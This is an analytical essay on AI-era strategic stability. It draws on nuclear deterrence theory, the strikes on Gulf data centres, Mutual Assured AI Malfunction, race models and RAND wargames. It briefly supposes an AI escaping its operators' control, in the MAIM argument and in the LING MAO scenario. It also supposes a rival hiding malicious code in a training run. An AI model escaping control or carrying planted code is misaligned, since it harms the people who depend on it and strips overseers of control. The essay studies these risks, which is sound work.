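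AWS had planned for smaller failures. It divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, which the usual recovery plans did not allow for. Although the zones were in separate buildings, they had a common failure mode because they were all in a country under attack.

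The March strike damaged one zone in Bahrain, and AWS advised customers there to move their work to other regions. Most did so before trouble at a second zone in April took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS acknowledged that it had permanently lost all data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

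So the data that survived generally had a copy somewhere else. Some customers could not make one, because government agencies, banks and hospitals in the region often have a legal duty to keep their data inside the country. Christian says they had to wait out the outage. Such rules protect data from foreign governments and thieves, but in a war they also keep every copy within range of the same drones.

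The UAE now seems to be drawing on most of the methods that American planners considered for the MX missile. It had planned to build a five-gigawatt AI complex, one of the largest outside the United States, on a single ten-square-mile campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the project will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and electronic jamming, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains.

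The report relies on unnamed sources, and the Emirati company leading the project says work is progressing as planned. Either way, concealment has already failed. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the construction site, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location.

### A few very large sites

Most of the world's largest AI data centres are in the United States, far from any current war, but they concentrate a lot of computing in a few places. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computers at each site can draw. In its November ranking, the largest was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, had been first in September and was now second at 946, followed by OpenAI's site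 at Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's real figure could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. The growth trend is clearer, with the computing capacity of the largest single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin may reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

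Sites this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them partly from satellite pictures and planning documents, and often works out a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. An attacker can do the same, and destroying some of the chillers can shut down a data centre without hitting the computers. Kahn notes that fences, cameras and guards protect these sites from intruders on the ground but not from air attack.

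The cost-exchange ratio also looks bad for the defender. The first gigawatt of the UAE campus will cost about $30 billion, and an attacker who spent $300 million on drones and missiles would be spending only one per cent of that. As with Wohlstetter's bombers, though, this compares the cost of a target with the cost of attacking it, and leaves out the cost of protecting it.

Losing a large site would also disrupt training more than the use of finished models. Training a leading model is easiest with a huge number of chips close together. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per user, and operators can spread the work over many smaller buildings. A country that lost its three largest sites might have to postpone its next model but could keep using its present ones if it had stored the weights elsewhere and had spare chips. Dispersal is therefore much more practical for keeping hospitals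 and armed forces supplied with AI during an emergency than for training.

### The six hurdles again

Some of the six hurdles Wohlstetter identified for a force that had to strike back apply equally well to a service that only has to keep running.

1. Peacetime operation must be affordable and safe for years. The AI counterpart is the cost of maintaining a fallback that people rarely use. A hospital has to train new staff to work on paper, and a bank has to pay for a second set of computers abroad. Safety and protection pull against each other here, as they did with bombers. Each extra copy of a model's weights makes sabotage easier to survive and theft easier to commit.

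2. The force must survive the attack. This carries over directly. In the Gulf, distant backups survived and neighbouring zones did not. Against a cyberattack, distance is less help, and the spare system has to run on software that the attacker's method does not affect.

3. Leaders must decide and get the order through. This also carries over, with the complication that private companies own most of the computers. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring a country's "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the moment the capacity is online. They give no figures, but they warn that a country with plenty of decentralised computing might get little from it in a crisis. Dispersal that helps computers survive can therefore make them slower to use.

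4. The weapons must reach enemy territory. This has no real counterpart. Wohlstetter was thinking about fuel and distance, and a restored power grid does not have to travel. A cyberattack in reply needs a way into the rival's networks, but what stands in its way is the rival's security, which belongs under the next hurdle.

5. The weapons must penetrate active defences. This applies only if the government retaliates. The rival has just gained better AI than anyone expected, and it may have used that AI to repair its own software before attacking. A reply that would have worked a month earlier could fail. AISI's simulated attacks are no guide to this, since nobody was defending the network.

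6. The weapons must destroy their targets despite shelters. The counterpart is weak. A government that wanted to undo the rival's advance would be trying to destroy a set of files, and the rival could keep copies in any number of places. It would have to threaten something else the rival values, and nobody knows how much harm would be enough.

A government that only wants to keep services running can stop after the third hurdle. But the attacker can then use the same weapon again, a problem that nuclear planners had in a milder form. A missile can be fired only once, whereas a method of breaking into a network works until defenders understand it and close the hole. A service restored from backup before then may go down again within the hour.

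### Five services with one flaw

The number of backups is a poor measure of survivability because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a country has five separate payment systems, and an attack has a 60 per cent chance of disabling each. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If all five rely on one piece of software and the attack exploits a flaw in it, they survive or fail together, and the chance of losing all five is 60 per cent. On average two systems survive in either case, so a planner who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

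Real systems are likely to fall in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker finds a flaw that all five share, and that otherwise each fails independently half the time. Each system's chance of failing is still 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The chance of losing all five is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵, or 22.5 per cent.

The planner might now buy five more systems like the first five, or add one that has the same 60 per cent chance of failing but has nothing in common with them.

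| How the original systems fail | All five fail | All ten fail, after adding five similar systems | All six fail, after adding one unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7.8% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 20% chance of a common flaw | 22.5% | 20.1% | 13.5% |
| Always together | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Adding five more systems helps a great deal if failures are independent, but achieves almost nothing if there is even a modest chance of a common flaw. In that case, adding a single unrelated system helps much more. The numbers are invented, but the ordering in the lower two rows is a good argument for keeping cash and paper records, which fail fairly often, but not because of software flaws.

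It can be hard to tell whether a backup shares a weakness with the system it backs up. Christian suggests that a company using AWS in the Gulf might keep an emergency copy with another provider in Europe. That avoids relying on the same provider or location, but the connection to the copy may still be vulnerable. Seventeen undersea cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, and Kahn reports that renewed threats to shipping had put that route in a conflict zone as well. If the cables were cut, a bank in Dubai could be unable to reach its backup records in Frankfurt.

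AI may make it easier to find flaws that many systems share. Generous and colleagues argue that when a result is easy to check, a government can make an enormous number of attempts and needs only one to succeed. Anyone searching software this way would do best to start with the components that the most systems share. Defenders can run the same search, and they have an advantage if they find a flaw first, because one repair can protect every system that uses the component. But they have to install the repair on all of those systems, and an attacker can use the flaw wherever they have not.

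### Deciding after the attack

Everyone could see that drones had hit AWS's data centres in the Gulf, and the company reported the damage within days. But even AWS, which owned the buildings, took six months to establish the full extent of the damage. At the end of April, it expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In mid-September, it announced that it had "exhausted every option" for recovering what remained in Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*.

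A cyberattack adds delays before the government can start deciding what to do. The victim may not notice the intrusion until weeks or months later, and if the victim is a company, the government may hear of it later still. A victim may never notice that its model weights were stolen.

Even after the discovery, the culprit may be unclear. Satellites can detect where a missile came from, but Generous and colleagues fear that AI could produce weapons whose origin is very difficult to trace, or disinformation that points to the wrong country. A leader who waited out a suspected nuclear attack would at least learn whether it had happened, but a leader could wait for weeks after a well-hidden cyberattack and learn little more.

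Many useful responses don't depend on identifying the attacker. Engineers can disconnect a hospital from a compromised network, or switch it to a backup, without knowing who broke in, and they can reconnect it if the alarm was false. Bombers that took off on warning could likewise turn back. It makes sense for a government to give operators this authority in advance, so that they can act without first having to reach a minister. The authority needs limits, though, because a power company that cut itself off at every false alarm would cause the kind of disruption an attacker wants.

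Retaliation cannot be undone and must target the right culprit, so it should wait for better evidence. A prime minister can spend a month on the investigation if hospitals and banks still function, but will be under pressure to act on a guess if the capital has no water. Good fallbacks for essential services therefore reduce the risk of punishing the wrong country, even if they don't help identify the attacker.

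### How long a fallback must last

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the MX missile would have an endurance of hours on aircraft and months on submarines. The Gulf strikes suggest that fallbacks for data centres also need to last months, since AWS was still working on two of its UAE zones in September. A business that had prepared for an outage of a few days would have needed its fallback for more than half a year. A clinic could probably use paper records for that long, but a large bank would find it much harder because its staff would fall further behind every day.

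If the attacker has better AI than the defenders, systems will stay in danger even after they are repaired, until the defenders can match that AI or have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. The closest public measure of how long catching up takes is the time gap between the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by comparing a new open-weight model with older closed models. On narrow tasks, the open model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that it was four to seven months behind the frontier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

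The gap was larger on the long attacks, which are closer to what a real intruder has to do. Even the four-month gap on narrow tasks is substantial. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the pace AISI measured, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the open one can.

A developer could restrict its strongest cyber model to grid operators and the makers of widely used software, so that they can find and repair flaws first. By the same figures, they would have perhaps four to seven months before anyone could download a similar model, and less if a competitor released an equally good one without restrictions. In that time a software company could fix many flaws. A water company could install the fixes if its equipment accepted them, but it could hardly replace old control systems that did not. Once people had downloaded the similar model,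 nobody could withdraw their copies.

This public lag is a weak guide to how long a secret advantage would last. AISI compared models it could obtain, which would not include a rival's secret system. Open-weight developers also know that the leading models exist and roughly what they can do, and can read the published research and study the models' answers. A surprised government that has only seen the effects of an attack would lack this help, and may not know what sort of method to look for.

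An AI system's general ability may also matter less than one unusual skill. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. A rival could be months behind on every public test and still have found a way to break a particular kind of encryption.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Pruet and colleagues note that the agency kept the discovery private for years before anyone described it openly. Academic researchers eventually found the idea independently, without a leak. An advance in AI might stay secret as long, or a spy might copy it within a week. A government could use the four to seven months that AISI measured to help decide the minimum supplies and trained staff its essential services need, but not to decide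 when to stand them down.

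## Sabotaging a rival's AI project on warning

Plans for riding out a rival's AI advance assume that the rival will achieve it. A government might prefer to stop the project before it succeeds. Nuclear strategists studied a similar temptation in the 1950s, and they worried most about both sides feeling it at once.

### Reciprocal fear

In their 1954 memorandum on protecting American bombers, Wohlstetter and Hoffman called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation". They warned that if the bombers could not survive a missile attack, the United States could hurt the Soviet Union badly only by striking first. They thought this "should make us rather trigger happy", and the Russians equally so, because any delay might let the other side strike first.

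The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other. Two governments might each have only a slight reason to attack. But if one fears an attack, it has an added reason to strike first, and the other can work this out and become more afraid in turn. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) called this a "multiplier" effect and tried to model two rational players who understand their predicament and still fall victim to it.

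A simple calculation, not Schelling's own, shows how such a multiplier could work. Suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds to that half the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. The probability rises to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, and settles at 10. In general, it settles at the original probability divided by (1 − k), where k is the fraction each side adds. If k is 0.8, the result is 25 per cent, and if k is 0.9, it is 50 per cent. The result increases because each side reacts more strongly to its fear of the other, while its own reasons for attacking stay the same.

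How strongly a government reacts should depend on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose it would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, 20 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither side attacked. It should strike once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 20 per cent likely. If the enemy's forces could survive and retaliate, it might lose 90 by striking first, and it should then wait until it is 90 per cent sure of an enemy attack. First-strike stability is the likelihood that neither side will launch a first strike over a given period. It is high when striking first offers little advantage, so each side has an interest in the survival of the other's forces as well as its own.

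Errors in warning systems complicate sabotage on warning. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling points out that a system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or mistake a seagull for a plane and provoke an attack that nobody intended. For a given budget, guarding more strictly against one error generally means guarding less strictly against the other. A government watching a rival's AI project could make either mistake, and it knows much less about what a threatening project looks like than an air defense operator knows about planes.

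### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the temptation to strike early as a deterrent. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage, and that this prospect will discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring a devastating reply. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position.

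The argument for sabotage starts with two ways a state's AI project could endanger other countries. The state might lose control of a highly capable AI, or keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. A rival that fears either outcome has a reason to stop the project and need not decide which is more likely. The argument also assumes that sabotage is relatively easy. If so, no state can expect to complete a bid for dominance, and none should start one.

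Hendrycks and colleagues cite nuclear precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb. These cases are better evidence that governments consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out.

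The possible forms of sabotage vary enormously in severity. Delaney, drawing partly on Hendrycks and colleagues, arranges them in ascending order:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections;
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and their power supplies;
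5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
6. nuclear explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics over a wide area.

Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the methods at the bottom of the list than those at the top. He assumes for simplicity that China would be trying to stop the United States, but the roles could be reversed. Russia might have more reason than China to try sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

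### What each side has to see

To make the threat work, a government must know that a rival's project exists, where its computers are and how close it is to a dangerous capability. After an attack, it must find out whether the damage was enough. The target must also realise that the damage was deliberate and work out what to stop doing to avoid more. If a training run fails for no apparent reason, the engineers will probably restart it.

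Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call preparing cyberattacks on data centres a "tame" problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They class surveillance of rival projects, thresholds for escalation, signals of intent and methods of verification as "wicked" problems, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They propose making data centres more transparent as part of the answer, but a state trying to gain a decisive lead in secret would have good reason to refuse or to mislead inspectors.

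Delaney suggests to people who favour MAIM that the United States should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", a very high standard of protection. Rivals could then watch American projects and, if alarmed, use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

Deliberately leaving a laboratory open to sabotage has a partial precedent in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which limited how far the United States and the Soviet Union could protect themselves from retaliation. But the treaty left each side exposed mainly to retaliation for its own attack, whereas a laboratory with deliberately weak security is exposed to the other side's first move. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better information security to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so a laboratory would have to find a way to keep out those thieves while leaving room for Chinese saboteurs.

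American analysts might see little of a closed Chinese project, and they would probably make mistakes even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is close to a decisive advance, and analysts identify 80 per cent of these but also wrongly raise the alarm about 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would identify 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and miss the other ten. They would also raise 95 false alarms about the 950 ordinary projects, so about seven alarms in ten would be false.

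These figures are invented, but they show why the method of sabotage matters. A cyberattack that spoils an ordinary training run by mistake wastes money and causes resentment, but the victim can usually repeat the run. A missile strike based on the same mistake could start a war.

### Preemption, despite the name

MAIM is a form of preemption, because the saboteur acts before the rival has attacked. Like launch on warning, it requires timely and correct information. Its evidence is weaker than launch on warning's, because a training run is not an attack and may never lead to one.

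The comparison with mutual assured destruction obscures an important difference in timing. A hidden submarine can still retaliate after an attack nobody foresaw, but the threat to sabotage an AI project may be worthless once the project has succeeded. MAIM therefore depends on timely warning, a dependence that second-strike planners had tried to remove.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that follows the nuclear model more closely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, an AI system that can match people across intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster during the AI race and keep as many options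 open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

AGI Rideout could work even if the United States failed to notice a rival's project, as long as the country could survive the result. But if a rival could gain the complete "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the United States might be unable to withstand it, and early sabotage would be the better choice. The choice between the strategies therefore depends heavily on how decisive the first AI advance is likely to be.

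### Thresholds and signals

Delaney argues that AI projects have no definite danger point. The United States could therefore add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to China to justify an attack.

Delaney's review, which draws on a response to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, offers two replies. One is that ambiguity can deter. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its aircraft were safe. The other is that a state can reveal its limits as it escalates. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show Washington what China objected to and leave time for negotiation.

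The jet example is less helpful than it looks, because both sides can see where the border is. Communicating through gradual escalation has a different weakness. Minor sabotage is safest for the saboteur when the victim cannot trace it, but then it sends no clear message. If China admitted responsibility, Washington would understand the message but would also know whom to punish.

Booth and Reddie's *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026) describes further difficulties with such threats. A government can test a missile in public to show that it works, but a cyber capability often loses its value once disclosed because the target can fix the weakness. A victim that finds an intruder may also be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying, preparing a later attack or trying to send a signal. Booth and Reddie consider cyberspace a poor fit for forms of deterrence that need clear signals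 and recognisable thresholds. They study the problem with wargames because, in the real world, cases where deterrence worked usually look the same as cases where there was nothing to deter.

### Repair and retaliation

A state might also continue its project despite sabotage, by moving the work to hardened underground data centres or spreading it over many sites. Delaney replies that computing is currently very centralised and that protecting it would take so much time and money that a rival could catch up. China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust its own model for military work. But American officials would discount such a claim, because a false one would take almost no effort to make.

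The record of cyberattacks is another reason for doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses. AI is likely to change all three, though not equally, so past operations are an imperfect guide to what a future saboteur could do. Their record still makes it risky to assume that a cyberattack would delay a major project for long.

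Sabotage also works better against equipment than against knowledge. Destroying a project's chips removes its lead if it led by having more chips than anyone else, but after an algorithmic breakthrough the researchers can resume work wherever they find other chips. MAIM is therefore weakest against the kind of advance that is also hardest to anticipate. Assassins could target the researchers, but they would have to kill everyone who understood the method, and somebody could have written it down.

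If covert methods fail, the saboteur has to consider more violent ones. Delaney thinks China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil, especially if Washington had promised it in advance. Data centres are also part of the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on one might look broader than its planners intended. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building AI infrastructure far from cities and clearly communicating the escalation ladder. Remote sites would reduce deaths, but they would not solve the problem seen in the Gulf, where the same company's data centres served banks and a foreign military.

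Delaney responds to the fear of escalation by arguing that the United States would want to avoid a major war much more than it wanted to dominate AI. China might make it easier for Washington to back down by offering to limit its own projects too. But American leaders might think giving way would look weak, or assume China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

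Delaney combines these considerations into a rough estimate that MAIM will restrain American AI development.

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence alone.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months.
- If both of those things happen, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

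Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Small changes in judgement have a large effect, raising the result to 39 per cent if each probability is ten percentage points higher and lowering it to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The estimate also includes outcomes that a Cold War planner would consider failures of deterrence. Delaney counts the middle premise as true only if attacks cause a substantial delay, so much of the 25 per cent covers scenarios in which China has already sabotaged American AI projects, possibly with missiles.

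### A race that ruin does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that governments will not slow down on their own just because they believe advanced AI could destroy them all. It bases this argument on a model of two players racing to deploy AGI. In the model, V is the value of AGI to the winner, and I is the sunk cost of the investment. D is the harm, in money, that each player suffers if the AI causes a global catastrophe, and π is the probability that deployment goes safely.

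In the nuclear case, a player that holds back can avoid the catastrophe. It gains V with probability π if it goes ahead, suffers D with probability 1 − π, and pays I either way. Going ahead is worthwhile only if V exceeds:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the threshold is about 12 when π is 0.9 and 910 when π is 0.1, so a sensible player demands a much larger prize as deployment becomes more dangerous.

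In the AI race, by contrast, Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. The player then faces the same chance of catastrophe and gets almost nothing even if the rival's AI works. Tan's full model also lets the players choose when to move, but a version with a single move shows why the size of the catastrophe ceases to matter:

πV − (1 − π)D − I = −(1 − π)D

The left side is the result of deploying and the right side is the result of waiting. The catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves a threshold of V = I/π. Tan calls the gap between this and the higher threshold the "suicide region". Inside it, players expect to lose by deploying, but they deploy anyway because they expect to lose more by waiting.

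| Chance that deployment is safe (π) | Prize needed in the race | Prize needed if waiting avoids catastrophe | Prize needed when both players' losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 910 | 1,810 |

Suppose the prize is 50 and deployment has only a one-in-ten chance of being safe. A player expects to lose 86 by deploying and 90 by waiting, so it deploys. A larger D would increase both expected losses by the same amount, so the player would still deploy.

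The cancellation is sensitive to what each player believes about the other. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will also hold back, waiting sometimes avoids catastrophe, and at π = 0.5 the prize needed in the race rises from 2 to 12. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), as Tan describes it, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Players in the earlier model can still choose to cooperate before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and expect the rival to accelerate.

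Tan also assumes that the loser of the race has no second strike. In the model, the winner gains such military, political and economic dominance that the loser's payoff is close to zero. Delaney gives reasons to doubt this assumption. A country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every warhead before the other side noticed, so dozens might survive.

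In the single-move version, suppose the loser's surviving forces would protect things worth 20 to it, provided the winner's AI did not cause a catastrophe. The prize needed in the race then rises by 20. At π = 0.9 it becomes about 21, which is above the threshold of 12, so the suicide region disappears. At π = 0.1 it becomes 30, still far below the threshold of 910, so the region remains. Surviving forces can protect the loser from the winner, but not either side from an AI that neither controls.

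Tan finds that two remedies would close the region. The first makes a player that deploys an unsafe AI liable for a private penalty of 2D, the combined loss of both players. Nobody could collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe, but Tan thinks the threat of it could still deter players beforehand. The second gives the loser a share of the prize. In the single-move version with π = 0.9, the share would have to be about 45 per cent to raise the race threshold to 12. Delaney doubts that a promise the United States made before gaining a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards, so China would have little reason to rely on such an offer.

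Smaller AI disasters would not stop the race either, according to Tan, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Even on Tan's assumptions, though, they might have some effect by persuading the players that deployment is less safe than they had thought. If the players' estimate of π fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the prize needed in the race would rise from 1.1 to 10. For players who could avoid the danger by waiting, the same fall would raise it much more, from 12 to 910.

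Tan's players can only deploy or wait. If they could also sabotage each other, a player who expected to get nothing for coming second would have a strong incentive to sabotage its rival. Successful sabotage would keep the rival from winning and its AI from causing a catastrophe. But a player who expected to be sabotaged would have another reason to hurry.

### The Cyber Surprise exercise

RAND has examined this temptation in its "Day After AGI" games, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* (2026) combines findings from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. One of the scenarios, "Cyber Surprise", comes close to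 testing sabotage on warning.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of this scenario, describes six sessions with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national-security officials. At the start, American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can write software, analyse it and fix its weaknesses. As the system comes into use, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks.

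Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications. Others cripple networks in Taiwan shortly before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but is inconclusive. The Chinese government might have ordered the attacks, LING MAO might be out of its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to act aggressively, either by sabotaging LING MAO or by using the remaining American access before it disappeared. Others suggested trying to steal the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in power rather than a temporary setback. They were willing to risk retaliation even though they had little reliable information about LING MAO's capabilities or the progress of comparable American systems.

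Their reaction resembles the one Wohlstetter and Hoffman feared, with access to enemy networks taking the place of vulnerable bombers. The first visible sign of LING MAO was that China had started repairing its own software, a defensive act. But the repairs threatened to deprive the United States of a weapon, which made waiting look risky. A state could therefore provoke an attack by improving its defences, even if it had no plan to attack anyone.

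The exercise is weaker evidence about what real governments would do. All the players took the American side and RAND wrote the Chinese moves, so the game could not test whether fear on one side would increase fear on the other. The players also learned about LING MAO at the start, a warning that a real government might not receive. And because it was a two-hour game, they did not face the consequences of starting a war.

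The players' beliefs may matter as much as the facts they are given. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another Day After AGI scenario, in which players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive responses. RAND has since begun playing a game called Breakwater to study when AI rivals might turn to cyberattacks or military force. The early games also examine how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the willingness to take risks. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) presents initial observations and hypotheses from these games.

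RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers another set of games, played over seven sessions, in which China exploited American public anger about AI and then physically attacked American AI infrastructure. The American players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack, and to decide who was responsible in time to respond. If China had meant gradual sabotage to show Washington its limits, it would have had trouble getting the message across.

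## Nuclear forces as protection against an unseen AI advance

The players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game accepted large risks because they feared a lasting shift of power towards China. A country with a secure nuclear second strike might have less reason to act hastily. If it could destroy its rival's cities even after the rival's best attack, it would not need to know what the rival had invented.

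Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) that the winner of an AI race could not impose its will on nuclear-armed rivals as long as those rivals could retaliate. The American economy is already almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get its way with either. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and is willing to take more risk.

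Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to watch rivals for rapid gains in AI, and they do not claim that warning is unnecessary. Whether a nuclear state could do without warning depends on how an attacker might use AI to defeat its retaliation. The attacker could find and destroy all the state's weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the network that carries the order to retaliate, or shoot down any surviving missiles.

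### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar cannot detect a submerged submarine and navies mostly listen for it. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

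AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for a submarine's wake. But a search network has to classify thousands or millions of signals an hour as submarine or noise. At a million signals an hour, wrongly reporting a submarine once in 100,000 would produce ten false contacts an hour. Operators can make the network less sensitive, but then it will miss more real submarines. Stefanick thinks better signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier oceans.

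Movement adds a separate difficulty, because a submarine can slip into an area that the searcher has already covered. If it moves at random, a standard approximation for the chance of detecting it at least once is:

1 − e^(−c)

Here c is the area the searcher has swept divided by the whole area. Sweeping the area once gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, and sweeping it three times gives 95 per cent. If the searches are independent, a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines means only a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all ten, the attacker needs a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. That means sweeping the area about seven times without losing any submarine it has already found.

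The attacker would then have to sink all the submarines at nearly the same moment. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if even one escaped. The defender can make escape more likely by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines near home, where their own aircraft, mines and sensors can threaten the forces hunting them. Stefanick expects new technology to do more to protect submarines than to find them, and thinks they will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

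*The Standstill Conundrum*, a 2021 essay, looks at much the same period and reaches the opposite conclusion. It predicts that satellites, new sensors and AI analysis will expose mobile missiles and submarines in 20 to 25 years. The case is stronger for land-based missiles, since commercial satellites can already photograph them several times a day. For submarines, it relies on quantum sensors that were still largely in the laboratory. The essay also expects all the main nuclear powers to lose their concealment at about the same time, whereas a secret AI advance would be dangerous because one country had pulled ahead.

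*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a more detailed version of the threat, in which large fleets of radar satellites would look for wakes, laser satellites could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. Stefanick found no public evidence that satellite radar could reliably track a deep, slow submarine across the open ocean. The scheme therefore depends on the drones, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them.

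Both sides have some historical support. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. But the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, which suggests that a country can keep relying on submarines that its rival can track.

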